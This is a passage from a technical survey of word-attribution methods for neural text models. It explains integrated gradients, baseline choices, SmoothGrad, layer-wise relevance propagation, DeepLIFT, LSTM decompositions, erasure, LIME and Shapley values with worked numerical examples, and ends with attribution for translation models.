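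This is saturation, and it is fairly harmless in this example because all three products shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Differentiating the score before the sigmoid also avoids the problem, which is a reason to use a logit as the target.

Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it can affect one word and spare another. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

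$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Adding a second input with a weak effect gives $F = f(x) + 0.2y$. At $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, the output is 1.2, of which 1 comes from $x$. Gradient times input gives 0 to $x$ and 0.2 to $y$, so it ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

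### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect gradients along a path instead of at the input alone. The path starts from a baseline, an uninformative input with embeddings $e'_1,\dots,e'_T$, and runs in a straight line to the real input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the embedding of token $t$ is $e'_t + \alpha(e_t - e'_t)$. Let $\nabla_t F(\alpha)$ be the gradient at that point. By the chain rule, the target score changes along the path at the rate

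$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_t (e_t - e'_t)\cdot \nabla_t F(\alpha)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(e) - F(e') = \sum_t\; \underbrace{(e_t - e'_t)\cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_t F(\alpha)\,d\alpha}_{\text{integrated gradient of token } t}$$

Integrated gradients multiplies each word's difference from the baseline by its average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input.

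Completeness holds only if one sums the products over the embedding's entries. Taking their L2 norm instead loses both the sign and the correct total.

In the three-word example with the sigmoid, take all zeros as the baseline. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the score before the sigmoid is $2.3\alpha$. The slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at the start of the path to 0.083 at the end, and its average is $0.409/2.3 = 0.178$. Multiplying this average by 0, 0.3 and 2.0 gives the last column:

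| Word | Gradient times input, raw score | Gradient times input, probability | Integrated gradients, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| dull | 2.0 | 0.166 | 0.356 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 0.190 | 0.409 |

The integrated gradients sum to the full change of 0.409. The method also corrects the ranking in the example with $x$ and $y$. The gradient for $x$ is 1 over the first half of the path, where $x$ is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, while $y$ keeps its score of 0.2.

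### How many steps

A program can't compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points on the path:

$$\phi(t) \approx (e_t - e'_t)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_t F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\right)$$

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes $m$ times as much computation as the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value. For a translation system built from LSTMs, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was so non-linear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the output and adding steps if the two don't match.

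Using too few steps can cause a large error, as the saturated recurrent unit $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ shows. A word sets the unit to 0.995, and it is still there five words later. If the unit had started at the baseline of 0, it would have stayed there, so the word should receive a score of 0.995. But about 97% of the change happens in the first hundredth of the path, where the slope reaches $3^5 = 243$ at the baseline. With 20 steps, the first point lies 5% of the way along, beyond the steep part, and the method returns a score below 0.001. Comparing the total score with the change in the output would reveal the error.

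### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they didn't trust the available tests. A common test removes the pixels with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. It may change because those pixels were important, or because the network had never seen such a damaged picture before. The researchers couldn't think of a test that separated the faults of the attribution method from those of the model and the altered data.

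They started with two requirements. The first is that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement on the flat function $f$. The second, implementation invariance, is that two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

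Integrated gradients meets both, but so do other methods. The scores still add up correctly along any path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore appeal to symmetry, which requires two features to get equal scores if they have equal values and swapping them never changes the output. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

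Other methods also satisfy the axioms if one averages over several paths. One, the Shapley-Shubik method from economics, switches the features on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

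The same ambiguity affects negation. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is present and $n$ be 1 if "not" is present, and let the sentiment score be $F = g(1-2n)$. "Good" alone scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. For "not good", with zero as the baseline, the two methods give:

| Word | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −1 |
| good | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | −3 | −1 |

The integrated gradients sum to the right total, but "good" gets 0 because it raises the score on the first half of the path and lowers it on the second. A reader could easily conclude that the word was irrelevant, although deleting it would change the score from −1 to 0. Gradient times input gives the exact effect of deleting each word on its own, because this $F$ is linear in each input separately. But its scores sum to −3 instead of −1, because it counts the interaction between the two words twice.

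Implementation invariance alone is also weak evidence of a method's quality. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that many methods satisfy it, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues also tried their method on text, using a convolutional network they trained to predict what type of answer a question about a table calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The scores highlighted "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, in line with handwritten rules for the task, and suggested a new rule based on "total number". In the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the network used "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. As with "Kolstad" in the newsgroup posts, this association is probably an accident of the training data,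 and developers hope attribution methods will reveal such mistakes.

### Baselines for text

Integrated gradients explain a model's output relative to its output on a baseline input, so the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. A black image works well for object recognition. For text, they chose all-zero embeddings. They acknowledged that this isn't a valid input, because no word has such an embedding, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the natural limiting case of an unimportant word.

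That argument depends on how a particular model learned its embeddings. A baseline's output also can't always be near zero for every class, because a two-class model's probabilities add up to 1. The toy model gives 0.5 for zero embeddings, which is at least neutral, but its integrated gradients then account for only the rise from 0.5 to 0.909.

Text models usually have a padding token, which fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Many users take its embedding as the baseline. BERT and similar models also have a mask token, which replaces hidden words during training and whose embedding is another option. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists the average embedding and random text as possible baselines. For their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set every source embedding to zero except those of the start- and end-of-sentence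 markers.

The choice of baseline can change the scores considerably, though each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. In the toy model without the sigmoid, if we replace the zero baseline with a padding vector of $(0.3, 0.1)$ at each position, the integrated gradient of each word is $g_t\, w\cdot(e_t - e'_t)$. This gives −0.5 for "the", 0.05 for "film" and 1.75 for "dull". "The" contributed nothing compared with zero, but compared with the padding token it lowers the score by ten times as much as "film" raises it.

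In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline. Training doesn't teach a model what the padding token means, so that token's embedding may be closer to some words than to others. The mask token replaces random words during training, so its embedding should be roughly equally close to every word. It does carry some information, since a masked language model learns to expect a real word in its place, but the model has at least been trained to process it.

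### The points between words

Another problem is that the vector halfway along the path from the baseline to "good" belongs to no word and is unlike any input the model was trained on. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, doubted that gradients at such points describe the model's normal behaviour. They measured the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest real word, and designed a path whose points are closer to real words.

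Their method builds the path backwards from the word to the baseline. It chooses an anchor word from the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It keeps every entry of the anchor's embedding that lies between the word's value and the baseline's value, and replaces each other entry with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the word's own. The result is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the anchor with the most entries already in range. The method then multiplies each gradient by the distance to the next point and adds up the results.

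Sanyal and Ren tried this on BERT and two variants, the smaller DistilBERT and the differently trained RoBERTa, with three datasets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. They reported better results than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In most of these tests, they removed or blanked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how much the model's probability for its prediction fell.

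It is less certain that the improvement came from staying close to real words. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the distance and one of the test scores averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation also uses very few points, because only three of the methods follow a path for which one can compute the distance. Anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary gave most of the gain on IMDB, scoring −0.834, compared with −0.446 for integrated gradients and −0.878 for the best version (lower is better). So having some real word nearby seems to have helped, but searching carefully for one added little.

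Enguehard objected to both methods because they move all the words at once. The model then has to process sentences in which every word is partway between its baseline and its real embedding, and these may mean something quite different from the original. His sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. He repeated the tests with both kinds of baseline. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after removing the highest-scoring 20% of words from the Treebank sentences, so higher is better.

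| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 0.112 | 0.076–0.085 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

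The discretized path beat the straight line with the padding baseline, as Sanyal and Ren had found. But when the baseline was the mask token, ordinary integrated gradients did better in 26 of 27 comparisons across all three collections and all three test scores. Switching to the mask token helped integrated gradients far more than the discretized path had. Much of the apparent benefit of staying near real words may therefore have come from compensating for a poor baseline.

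The sequential method does best in the table, but the reason is simpler than its formula suggests. Only one word changes along each path, so by completeness that word's score is

$$F(e) - F(e \text{ with word } t \text{ masked})$$

apart from a scaling factor that is the same for the whole sentence. One could get this number by masking the word and running the model once more, with no gradients at all. Enguehard used 50 gradient steps per word, and the computation for 2,000 IMDB reviews took around five days for BERT on a single graphics processor. The method is in effect an expensive form of word removal. It isn't surprising that it does well on tests that remove words. It also gives up completeness for the sentence as a whole, since each word has its own baseline.

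These experiments also suggest that, beyond a certain accuracy, a more exact integral doesn't improve the scores much. When Enguehard raised the number of steps for ordinary integrated gradients from 50 to 250, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output shrank from 0.304 to 0.055, but the result on the removal test barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352. When Sanyal and Ren added points to their path, the error fell from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the test score became slightly worse. Checking the sum still catches large errors like the one in the recurrent unit.

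In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) proposed another non-linear path that stays close to real words. They reported better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### SmoothGrad

A gradient can also mislead when the function isn't flat. For example, the graph of $F(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of a line with slope 1, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. The derivative at any one point therefore gives almost no information about how $x$ affects the output on a larger scale.

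Smilkov and colleagues suspected that something similar makes gradient maps of images look noisy. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients can jump from one piece to the next. To check, they moved an image slightly towards a version that people couldn't tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

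Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\widehat{\nabla}F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla F(e + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

$\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. In the sine example, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ covers many oscillations, and with enough samples the average is very close to 1. In general, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of $F$, which replaces the value at each point with the mean of the values around it. One can apply the same averaging to gradient times input or to integrated gradients.

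For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. This is evidence of plausibility, but they also noted that the speckles in a gradient map might reflect how the network really classifies images, in which case smoothing would hide that information.

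For text, Ding and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and 30 samples, and took the dot product as before. They tuned these settings on only 30 sentences. In their Transformer, unsmoothed gradient times input was extremely noisy, and smoothing it greatly improved the match between source words and translated words. With too little noise, the copies stayed so close to the original that averaging added hardly any information, and with $\sigma = 0.3$ the matches were almost random.

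Ding and colleagues also hoped SmoothGrad would deal with saturation, but that works only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat above 1 and has slope 1 below it. At $x = 2$, noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ almost never moves the input below 1, so the average gradient is still 0. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the samples fall below 1, and the average rises to 0.16. Integrated gradients gives an average of 0.5 because half of its path from 0 to 2 lies on the slope.

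Larger noise brings back the problem of invalid inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad often pushes pixels outside their permitted range, and attributes part of the noise that remains in its maps to these samples. Embeddings have no such simple range, but noisy ones are even less likely to be valid. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ to each of an embedding's 400 entries moves it about $0.15 \times \sqrt{400} = 3$ units in a random direction, where there is almost certainly no word.

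## Relevance propagation and word removal

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad make up for the weaknesses of a single gradient by averaging gradients over many altered inputs. Some of the main alternatives divide the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every word has a share. Others remove a word, rerun the model and record how much the score changes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

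Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for feed-forward networks. LRP divides the target score, usually a logit, among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on to the embeddings. A neuron's share is called its relevance, and a word's score is the total relevance of its embedding's entries.

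Each neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j)$$

The epsilon rule, a common choice for text, splits the neuron's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input $i$ added to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, then $z_j = 2$, and the inputs get 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. The small constant $\epsilon$, often 0.001, prevents division by zero. The fractions can still become very large when large positive and negative inputs almost cancel. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces them but also absorbs some of the relevance.

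Because no layer creates or destroys relevance, the word scores should add up to the logit. This property of LRP, called conservation, resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, except that there is no baseline to subtract. In practice the total falls short because the constants $b_j$ also receive a share, which never reaches the words. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) also tried dividing that share equally among the neuron's inputs. This made the sum exact but gave slightly worse results when they tested the scores by deleting words, so they kept the simpler rule.

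LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, like the plain gradient. Bastings and Filippova note that, unlike with the gradient, someone has to program the backward pass, with a separate rule for each kind of layer.

### When LRP is gradient times input

In a network whose only non-linear function is the ReLU, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Poerner and colleagues credit this result to Kindermans and colleagues (2016). One can check it by working down from the output. Suppose that for every neuron $j$ in some layer, $R_j = a_j\,\partial F/\partial a_j$, where $F$ is the logit. The epsilon rule then gives a neuron one layer below

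$$R_i = \sum_j a_i w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

For a ReLU, $a_j/z_j$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, which is also the slope of the ReLU. The sum therefore equals $a_i\,\partial F/\partial a_i$, and the same relation holds one layer down. It holds in the top layer because the logit is a weighted sum, so it holds in every layer. There is therefore little reason to program LRP for a convolutional text classifier with ReLUs, since multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same scores.

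The two methods differ for other activation functions. A tanh unit with $z_j = 3$ has a slope of about 0.01, but $a_j/z_j$ is about 0.33. LRP in effect uses the average slope between 0 and $z_j$ instead of the slope at $z_j$, so it handles saturation better in such a unit. In the recurrent unit $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$, the gradient is multiplied by about 0.03 at each step, while LRP passes back nearly all the relevance because each state has only one input.

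LRP doesn't solve the problem for ReLUs. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU is inactive, so the constant 1 gets all the relevance and $x$ gets none.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues (2017), applies the same idea to differences from a baseline. The program runs the network on both the real input and the baseline, and shares out the difference between the two logits. In the version that Poerner and colleagues used, with bars marking baseline values, the rule is

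$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i - \bar a_i)\,w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\,R_j$$

plus a small constant in the denominator, as before. The constants $b_j$ cancel out because they are the same in both runs, so they no longer absorb any relevance.

For the same $f$ and a baseline of $x = 0$, the ReLU's output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at $x = 2$, which raises $f$ from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives the ReLU a relevance of 1 and passes all of it to $x$. Integrated gradients gives $x$ the same relevance but needs many gradient computations, while DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

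DeepLIFT has the same difficulty with baselines as integrated gradients, since all-zero embeddings are no more natural a baseline for it. Sundararajan and colleagues had another objection, which also applies to LRP. Both methods replace the slopes of individual units with ratios of finite differences, and the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios. The methods can therefore assign different scores to the same input in two networks that compute the same function.

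### Gates

An LSTM also multiplies pairs of neurons, and the epsilon rule covers only sums. In each such product, one factor is a gate $g$ and the other is a signal $s$. Arras and colleagues proposed giving the signal everything:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

They argue that the gate's effect is already in the numbers. If a gate lets through only a tenth of a signal, the product adds little to the next layer and so receives little relevance to pass on. The rule amounts to treating the gate's value as a fixed weight. For the memory update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, it gives, entry by entry and without $\epsilon$,

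$$R(\tilde c_t) = \frac{i_t\,\tilde c_t}{c_t}\,R(c_t), \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t)$$

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) applied this rule backward through many steps of a simplified LSTM. The relevance of what a word added to memory is proportional to the product of all later forget gates. If every gate is 0.9, about 35% of the relevance remains after ten steps. This decay is correct in the limited sense that the memory itself fades by the same factor.

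The 2017 experiments applied the rule to the bidirectional LSTM of Li and colleagues. With "very negative" as the target class, "not" got a positive score before words like "funny" and "good", and a negative one before "horrible". The same word thus counted for or against the class depending on what followed. Arras and colleagues also listed the highest-scoring words for "very positive" across 2,210 test sentences. The squared gradient norm put "broken-down" and "mournfully" on the list, while LRP chose "funnier", "charm" and "polished". (Both lists include "wall".)

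The rule fails to assign relevance to words that affect the score only by opening or closing a gate. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the score unless "not" closes its gate. "Not good" then scores 0, and LRP gives "not" a relevance of 0, although deleting "not" would raise the score to 1.

Arras and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in a simple game where a player collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. The network recorded that the player had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. LRP assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. When the researchers also assigned relevance to the gates, for example by splitting it equally between gate and signal, the moneybag received some. But on ordinary sentiment LSTMs, these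 alternative rules identified important words hardly better than chance.

### Splitting up an LSTM's memory

*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) uses the LSTM's own equations to score words. The first version takes the difference in memory before and after each word and passes it through the final output gate $o_T$ and the class weights $w_k$. This gave many false positives because it ignores what happens after each word. For example, a later forget gate may erase what the word added to memory.

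The second version, cell decomposition, first multiplies each memory state by the forget gates still to come. If $\pi_t = f_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T$ is the fraction of the memory at step $t$ that survives to the end, the score is

$$\phi(t) = w_k \cdot \Big( o_T \odot \big[\tanh(\pi_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(\pi_{t-1} \odot c_{t-1})\big] \Big)$$

The scores sum to exactly the logit without its constant, because neighbouring terms cancel. A single forward pass produces all the values.

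A memory with one entry shows the difference between the versions. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the tanh and sets the output gate and class weight to 1. In the text "good but dull", the word "but" makes the network forget most of what came before.

| Word | Forget gate | New content | Memory afterwards | Change in memory | Cell decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
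| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| dull | 1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sum | | | | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Cell decomposition correctly shows that little of "good" is left. However, it gives "but" a score of 0, even though that word erased most of "good". The cruder version gives "but" a nonzero score. Cell decomposition has the same flaw as LRP's gate rule, and Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses information that doesn't travel along the memory's additive path.

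Murdoch and Szlam used the scores to turn LSTMs into lists of phrases. They looked for phrases that consistently favoured one class, ranked them, and built a classifier that returns the class of the first phrase it finds. For reviews from the website Yelp, the list included "hidden gem" and "won't be back". The classifier labelled 86.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Some of the LSTM's advantage came from using context. In one negative film review, the list matched "witty dialogue", but the reviewer was complaining about how casually the film treated it.

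### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, wanted scores for phrases, including the effect that words have on each other. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits every state of the LSTM into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes from a chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. The phrase's score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot \beta_T$, where $T$ is the last position in the text.

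To compute the split, the method first writes each gate, and the new content it multiplies, as a sum of terms for the current word, the two parts of the previous state and the constant. It then multiplies out the products in the memory update. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant, go into $\beta$, and any term that involves something outside the phrase goes into $\gamma$. The method then splits the tanh of the memory in the same way, but doesn't split the output gate because this brought no improvement.

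The difficult step is writing a non-linear function of a sum as a sum of separate terms. For $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, the method averages over the two possible orders:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

With $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 1$, the total is 0.995. If $y_1$ came first, it would get 0.964, leaving 0.031 for $y_2$. Averaging over both orders gives $y_1$ 0.599 and $y_2$ 0.396. There are never more than four terms, so there are at most 24 orders to average over.

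Murdoch and colleagues illustrate the result with the negative phrase "used to be my favorite". Gradient times input, integrated gradients, cell decomposition and word removal all rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, while contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues present this as a failure of the older methods, but those methods may measure something different. In this sentence, "favorite" may well make the LSTM's output more negative, because "used to be" has little effect without something to negate. Contextual decomposition instead estimates what a phrase contributes on its own.

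The method can also measure how words interact. For negation, the interaction is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negating word and the words it negates. In the earlier toy model, where "good" scores 1, "not" alone scores 0 and "not good" scores −1, the interaction is $-1 - 0 - 1 = -2$. Murdoch and colleagues computed this interaction in a sentiment LSTM for many phrases that negate a negative, like "isn't a bad film", or a positive, like "isn't very interesting". The values for the two kinds of phrase formed clearly separate groups, so the network had learned to reverse sentiment in both directions.

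Each phrase needs its own run of the decomposition, and a 20-word sentence has 210 phrases, including single words. The scores also depend on conventions, because the network's equations don't determine how to split the true state into the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, calls it an approximation because the contributions of the words interact non-linearly. It identifies the division of credit between the phrase and its interactions as another source of error.

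### Removing a word

Erasure needs no knowledge of the network's structure. One sets a word's embedding to zero, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$\phi(t) = F(e) - F(e \text{ with } e_t = 0)$$

Gradient times input estimates this quantity. Computing it directly for each word in a text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ forward passes, one for the original text and one per word.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version. They measured the fractional increase in loss on the correct label when a word is removed, averaged over all test sentences containing that word. (Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reverse the signs of the reported scores.) "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their bidirectional LSTM, 32 in a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. They attributed the LSTMs'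 higher scores to their gates, as in the earlier heatmap experiment.

However, the relative measure exaggerates this difference, because a more confident model gets higher scores for a similar change in probability. If the probability of the correct label falls from 99% to 90%, the loss rises to more than ten times its original value, for a score of 9.5. If it falls from 60% to 50%, the score is only 0.36.

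Negative scores were useful for finding errors because they mark words whose removal improves the prediction, such as "bonehead" in the very positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues also erased single entries of the embeddings. With the popular pretrained GloVe embeddings, entry 31, which largely tracked how common a word was, dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and trained again, entry 26 became dominant, and deleting both didn't reduce accuracy. So erasure finds what a particular trained model depends on, but a model trained without it may be just as accurate.

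Removing one word at a time fails when several words provide the same evidence. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb" and either is enough for a positive label, removing one doesn't change the label, so both score zero. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Poerner and colleagues removed every run of three or seven words that contains the target word and averaged the effects, which helps only if the redundant words are close together.

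### Sentences with holes

Instead of zeroing the embedding, one can delete the word and close the gap. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, did this with a GRU network that reads image captions. They compared the final state for the full sentence $S$ with the final state for the sentence without word $i$:

$$\text{omission}(i,S) = 1 - \cos\big(h(S),\, h(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

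In one caption, "pizza" had the highest omission score. The network's closest match for the full caption, among a set of photographs, was a pizza on a plate, but after the word was removed it was a table with dishes that looked like salad. The part of the network that predicts images was most sensitive to nouns, while the part that predicts the next word spread its sensitivity more evenly. The omission score has no sign and no target class because it measures only how far the sentence's representation changes direction when a word is removed, regardless of how the output layer uses that representation.

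Neither zeroing a word's embedding nor deleting the word leaves a normal sentence. No training text contains an all-zero embedding, and an LSTM that reads one still updates its memory, because its gates also depend on the previous state and on bias terms. Deletion can break the grammar or bring together words that were apart. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its behaviour on them is largely accidental. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to removing pixels on the grounds that the prediction may change because the input is so unusual, and Bastings and Filippova raise the same objection to removing words. Models such as BERT see mask tokens in pretraining, which makes a mask token a less unusual replacement, although the text used to fine-tune these models often contains none.

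### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), removes several words at a time, in many different combinations. It runs the model on the altered texts and fits a linear model, called a surrogate, that predicts the original model's output from which words are present. The surrogate's weights are the word scores.

LIME's original sampling treats a text as a bag of words, which is unsuitable for models that depend on word order. Poerner and colleagues therefore proposed LIMSSE, which samples unbroken substrings of one to six words. If $v$ holds one weight per word and $m_n$ marks with ones the words in substring $Z_n$, LIMSSE chooses the $v$ that minimises

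$$\sum_n \big(m_n \cdot v - F(Z_n)\big)^2$$

LIMSSE uses 3,000 substrings per text, which makes it far slower than LRP. Each substring is an unbroken run of words, but a six-word window can't show how distant words interact. For a network that predicts whether the next verb is singular, it highlighted any singular noun, whether or not that noun was the subject.

A word's Shapley value, the score produced by the Shapley-Shubik method, is the average change in $F$ when the word is added to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the words. Contextual decomposition averages in the same way inside the gates. The table shows four methods applied to "not good" from the toy model and to a review with two duplicate words, for which $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 1.

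| Method | "not", "good" | Two duplicate words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Erasure | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | −1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Erasure compares the full text only with the text missing one word, so in both examples it double-counts or misses the words' joint effect. Shapley values always add up to the total change in $F$, but they require the model's output for every subset of the words. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, so in practice one has to sample them. Most subsets are also missing many words, which makes them even less like the model's training text than a sentence with one word removed.

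## Linking output words to input words in sequence-to-sequence models

The methods described so far, from the gradient norm to Shapley values, explain one output at a time. This suits a classifier, which produces only one output per input, but a sequence-to-sequence model turns one text into another and produces a new output for each word. In translation, the most studied case, researchers wanted to know which source words influenced each word of the translation.

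### One row per output word

For a source sentence $x = (x_1,\dots,x_M)$, a translation model gives the translation $y = (y_1,\dots,y_N)$ the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},\,x)$$

Each factor is the prediction of one word and can serve as a target score $F_n$. An attribution method applied to $F_n$ returns one score per source word. Stacking these scores for all $N$ output words gives a contribution matrix, with one row per output word and one column per source word.

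At step $n$, the decoder takes as input both the source words and the target prefix, which is the $n - 1$ words it has already generated. The prefix words also have embeddings, so an attribution method can score them in the same way, and row $n$ then has $M + n - 1$ entries. For 20 source words and 20 output words, the prefix adds 190 scores to the 400 for the source.

The prefix can influence the next output word more than the source does. For example, after "ladies and", the source adds little to the prediction of "gentlemen". A matrix without prefix columns would hide this, because each row would still have a highest-scoring source word, even if its score were small.

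Each row also takes the prefix as given. Suppose a German speech begins "Damen und Herren". "Damen" leads the model to write "ladies", and "ladies and" then makes "gentlemen" almost certain. The row for "gentlemen" doesn't include this indirect influence of "Damen". Extending the gradient back through the choice of "ladies" wouldn't capture it either, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful derivative.

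Gradient methods fill the matrix row by row, with one backward pass for each output word. If the decoder receives the finished translation as its prefix, a single forward pass gives the probabilities of all the output words, so word removal can fill a whole column by running the model once without that source word. For 20 source words and 20 output words, both methods need around 20 passes, and the gradient loses much of the speed advantage it has in classification. Integrated gradients is far slower, needing 6,000 backward passes for the same matrix if it uses 300 steps per output word.

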